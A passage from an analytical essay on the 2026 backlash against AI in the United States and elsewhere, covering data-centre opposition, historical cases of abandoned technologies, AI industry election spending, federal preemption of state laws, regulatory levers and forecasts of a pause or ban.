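A few people have already turned to violence. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Days later, San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Neither attack injured anyone. Vandals have also burned driverless cars, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

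These attacks are serious crimes, but they are far from the organised campaign de Garis described. The main groups opposing AI use lawful or non-violent methods, and opponents of data centres have achieved far more through petitions and ballots than anyone has by firebombing. De Garis expected the narrowing gap between human and machine intelligence to drive the conflict, but local campaigners more often talk about water and electricity.

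### A broad coalition with different aims

The opposition now includes homeowners, environmental groups, some unions, scientists, clergy and AI company employees. In December 2025 more than 230 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on data centres, in a letter from the campaign group Food & Water Watch that called generative AI and cryptocurrency generational threats (Gurley, 2025). Mahoney traces much of the wider movement to an earlier campaign by Black community groups in Memphis against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility there.

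The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to pause data-centre construction nationwide. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that he and Bannon both attack AI as a threat to working people. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both object to the power of a few technology companies.

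A moratorium suits this coalition because its members don't have to agree on what should follow. A town can use the time to write rules on noise and water. An environmental group may hope to make the halt permanent, while people who fear superintelligence want to delay the next generation of models. In the Milltown Partners survey, 49 percent supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16 percent opposed it.

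Their aims diverge once the moratorium ends. Moving a data centre to another state or country would satisfy its neighbours but not people who fear the models it runs. If electricity were cheap, households would worry less about their bills, but programmers would still worry about their jobs. Labour is divided too, because construction workers can earn good wages building data centres that may later run software that replaces other workers.

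Sharing the profits could divide the coalition further. Sanders and Trump have both said they support some kind of public fund that would distribute wealth from AI to all Americans. Many people who now resent AI companies' profits might welcome the payments, which would give them a financial reason to want those companies to keep growing.

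## Could opposition halt a technology this profitable?

Several past attempts to stop a technology have at least partly succeeded, even where the technology promised large benefits. Bostrom predicted that a ban on AI would probably fail, but he cited no earlier attempts, successful or not.

### Five earlier attempts

In the 1960s the American government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707. Campaigners objected to its sonic booms and airport noise, and many economists doubted that it would make money. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. Private investors would not take over the cost, so Boeing abandoned the aircraft. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Travellers could still take ordinary jets, which took a few hours longer on long journeys.

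Nuclear power was already a working industry when opposition grew. Until about 1970, the cost of new capacity fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. Stricter rules and public opposition then raised costs and led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The research group AI Impacts estimates, in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Italy banned nuclear power, while France made it the country's main source of electricity.

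European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998. Many shoppers had lost trust in food regulators during the "mad cow" crisis, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients, and farmers could easily keep buying ordinary seed. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize. The restrictions had little effect elsewhere. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina plant GM crops on a large scale, and European farmers feed their animals on imported GM soya.

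Opponents of human reproductive cloning have done better. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has verified the birth of a human clone. There is no global treaty against the practice, only a non-binding United Nations declaration from 2005, but most scientists consider the attempt dangerous and wrong, and very few people want a clone.

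The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, failed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the mills kept mechanising. Farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s were more successful. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Labour was so cheap that a machine saved a farmer little, whereas a mill owner without machines would have lost his business to other mills.

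### What separated success from failure

| What helped opponents | Earlier example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early action | Nobody had a business selling human clones | Companies have customers and have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Good substitutes | Ordinary jets, ordinary seed | People can still do most of the work, but more slowly and at greater cost |
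| Few producers | One American company was building the supersonic airliner | A few companies lead, and others are months behind |
| Visible sites | Nobody can hide a nuclear power station | Data centres are easy to see, but the work inside them is not |
| Weak military value | GM crops and cloning win no wars | Armed forces want AI and fear their rivals' AI |

AI Impacts describes how opponents intervened even earlier in geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. This could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments. Most researchers avoided the subject for years, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. A taboo that depends on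 a small research community can be strong but fragile, and AI researchers are now too numerous and too committed to their careers for one to form easily.

Profit is another difference between AI and most of these cases. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from the technology and held back because of harm to others. But much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell, so the company stood to gain only part of the technology's value. AI Impacts considers this gap the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge for much of what they produce. In 2023 AI Impacts put the world's annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, and Anthropic alone raised more than that in the first half of 2026.

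Partial success may also be worth less to opponents of AI than to opponents of nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks that halving the number of power stations would roughly halve the problem. But if a single superintelligence could endanger everybody, stopping nine out of ten developers would not be enough.

States sometimes forgo a technology despite its military value. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a weapon. However, many of the states that ended up without one relied on a nuclear-armed ally, and the most powerful states kept their weapons.

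### Which cases people remember

Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that states didn't build. Few have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the American programme to control the weather in wartime. When people learn of such a project, they often assume it could never have worked. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would predict from rational self-interest, and more than people at the time expected.

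A list of abandoned technologies can make opposition look more effective than it was. Some of the technologies were impractical, such as the nuclear-powered aircraft, which was expensive as well as dangerous. The list also leaves out the technologies that opponents failed to stop, so it can't give a success rate. Twenty cases of restraint would be impressive out of 40 attempts, but not out of a thousand.

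Maas himself doubted that the record would help much with AI. States have found it easier to give up technologies that needed many years of work before they earned anything, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI earns money at every stage and belongs to many companies. Maas also thought the public had little or no aversion to AI, but he wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and the polls and ballot measures of 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

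### Why governments hesitate to stop AI

Many voters and governments would lose money if AI development stopped. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Investors seem to have expected tougher rules, although other news may have contributed. Pension funds and ordinary savers own many of these shares, so a politician who halted AI would have to answer for their losses as well as those of AI companies.

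Governments also hope AI will speed up their slow economic growth. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that rich countries can keep their pension and health-care promises only if their economies continue to grow. He expects them to remove obstacles to AI, such as planning rules and limits on electricity use, and to give its developers money and protection. The more a government has invested in AI companies, the more it would lose by stopping them.

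Rivalry with China strengthens both motives, since each government can tell its voters that a pause would give the other the lead. Open-weight models are a more practical obstacle, because if the United States banned its own frontier models, customers could switch to an open-weight model that is almost as good. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

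Open-weight models make it very hard to take away AI capabilities that people already have, but they don't ensure further progress. Developers of open-weight models also need chips, and some train on answers from the leading models. If the leading developers stopped, the others would probably catch up and then advance more slowly.

### Election spending

The AI industry has also tried to influence who makes the rules. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

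The money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier models and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

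The networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest share of that, $4.8 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

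Democrats, meanwhile, attacked the technology industry in their advertising. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with such advertisements, which by some estimates cost $60 million. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for regulation and wants Democrats to continue these attacks, so it has reason to stress their success. The advertisements' most common themes were the cost of living and political corruption, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win, though few voters named AI as their deciding issue.

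The industry's money may still have worked in ways that election results don't show. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the spending as an attempt to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill. AI companies could also afford to spend far more.

### The fight over state laws

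Opponents of AI have had more success in state governments than in Congress, so the industry and its allies want federal law to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republican lawmakers tried again to block state enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

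The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal attempt to do so since that month. Congress could override the states, but only by passing a law.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan made the most serious attempt to override state laws on AI development. Their draft would override those laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*,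 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

A federal law that preempts state AI rules need not weaken regulation. Strict national limits would restrain developers more than disclosure rules that differ across 50 states, and no state can negotiate with China. But if the law overrode state rules and put little in their place, opponents could no longer regulate AI through the states, where they have been most effective.

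### Where governments could stop AI

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. A few governments could therefore limit the supply to every AI developer, at least until China learned to make comparable chips.

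Cutting off new chips would slow AI progress without stopping it, because researchers also find ways to get more from the chips they have:

effective computing power = computing power × efficiency of training methods

Suppose computing power for the largest models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, within the range Epoch AI found, and efficiency triples each year. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of 13.5 a year and reaches 1,000 times its starting level in about 2.7 years. If the supply of chips froze and efficiency kept tripling each year, the same growth would take 6.3 years. The real delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods, or shorter if AI took over more of the research.

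Refusing a data centre electricity or a building permit in one place may only move it elsewhere. A national government would limit AI much more if it refused permits throughout the country, though developers might then build abroad.

A law requiring AI developers to insure against the harm their models might cause could halt a project without banning it, because a company that could not find an insurer would have to stop. But governments may limit liability instead, as the United States did for nuclear power. When insurers would not cover the full risk of reactor accidents, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability so that companies would still build reactors.

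Governments could also give orders directly to the few companies that build frontier models. The United States lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, after the company added safeguards, according to a news video accompanying Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). This suggests that a government can make a leading developer change a model. But export controls restrict who can use a model abroad, and the developer can still train a better one.

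All these methods also face the problem that inspectors can't easily tell what a data centre's chips are doing.

### What governments have done so far

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide sales. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but the company could still use it for research elsewhere.

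In the United States, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, imposes similar requirements from January 2027. Neither law limits how capable a model may be. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Congress has done little, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

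That month, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a limit on AI capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Employees of several leading AI companies support the bill.

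Despite its name, the bill would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence. This ban is a definite answer to Bostrom's claim that opponents could not plausibly name a point where AI should stop. The bill would be difficult to apply because officials would have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range" and whether to compare a model with average people or experts. On a strict reading, some models already on sale might be illegal.

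AI Impacts points out that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something useful. This helps explain why scientists did not deliberately infect volunteers to test Covid vaccines until several vaccines already had approval, although doing so earlier might have saved thousands of lives. If the new agency had to approve each advanced model and faced the same incentives, it would probably be cautious too, even if critics complained about lost profits.

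Diplomats have not agreed on any limit to what AI may do. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without details, while China said in its account that AI must stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

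On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

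| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Not in training, but officials can withdraw a model from sale |
| California's and New York's laws | Binding now in California, from January 2027 in New York | No, mainly disclosure |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Not law | No, mainly audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Yes, at about human level |
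| US–China talks | No published limits | Not yet |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | No, testing and warnings |
| UN framework | A request to governments | Depends on what countries agree |

Disclosure can still lead to limits, because a legislature that wants to ban a dangerous ability must first find out which models have it. Some binding rules already restrict computing power, including New York's moratorium on very large data centres, though officials adopted them mainly because of electricity and water use.

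### Does opposition lose its power as AI improves?

Opponents may have more power now than they will later. Carvalho argues that European elites gave workers the vote and public services in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots could stop production. Owners also needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots did the work, a strike would no longer stop production, and owners would have less reason to pay for schools or hospitals.

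Taxes create a similar dependence. In the United States, income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's pay. If AI replaced many workers, this revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Carvalho expects governments to turn to AI companies for the money and to give those companies a say in how to spend it. Other countries might struggle to tax American AI companies, because the companies could move their profits to tax havens.

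In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) compare a government that lives on AI profits to an oil state. A ruler with oil revenue does not need taxpayers' cooperation and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government with AI profits might likewise listen less to voters, while still holding elections. AI could also help a government predict protests, and could replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Carvalho cites evidence that local governments in China already respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduce unrest.

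If this argument is right, the timing Bostrom describes is very bad for opponents. They would become strong when AI reached human level, just as employers and governments stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues add that there may be no single event to alert people to the danger, because each company or government would hand over a little more work to AI only to keep up with its competitors.

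But workers' power might rise before it falls. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day and its workers strike for ten days. If people do all the work, the strike costs the company $100 million in revenue. If AI keeps 80 percent of production going, the loss falls to $20 million. But if AI does 90 percent of the tasks and nothing can leave the factory until people do the rest, a strike by those few people costs the full $100 million. They lose this power only when AI can do their tasks too. Dockworkers and electricians may therefore keep their influence much longer than office workers.

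People can also vote whether or not they work. Retired people can't strike, yet politicians in many democracies protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. The comparison with oil states is therefore more worrying for countries where courts and elections are already weak. Carvalho himself presents the collapse of democracy as an unlikely worst case and thinks the danger would be smaller if advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run.

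In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of human influence could reinforce itself, but hardly any in which people would fight back. He expects serious conflict to begin before machines surpass people, because people act on what they think is coming. The workers at risk now include skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the Luddites did. He accepts that current protests are too small to halt AI, but thinks they could grow quickly if they joined with other grievances.

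The events of 2026 support part of this objection, since Americans have begun to organise while most of them still have jobs and votes that count. But people can resist and still lose, as the Luddites did. Opponents would keep more of their present power if they used it to win lasting rights, such as a legal requirement for public approval of the most capable systems. By the end of a one-year moratorium, by contrast, AI companies would be richer and governments perhaps more dependent on them.

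### Forecasts of a pause or ban

Forecasters publish dates for superhuman AI far more often than they publish odds that governments will stop it. The 35 to 65 percent chance of such AI before 2028 that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who wants an overall probability has to supply the missing number:

overall chance = chance without a slowdown × (1 − chance of an effective slowdown)

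If an effective slowdown had a 20 percent chance of happening in time and were certain to delay such AI beyond 2027, the range would fall to 28–52 percent.

People who have made predictions without giving numbers have mostly doubted that a ban will happen. In January 2025 Carvalho wrote that policymakers would not contain AI even if they could, because they need the growth. The Associated Press gave Sanders and Casar's bill "long odds" in September 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, but many of them have not supported a ban, and Trump could veto one. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Unless many Republicans changed sides, a federal ban would need Trump's consent until his term ends in January 2029. That is more than a year after Lifland and colleagues expect the first superhuman AI researcher.
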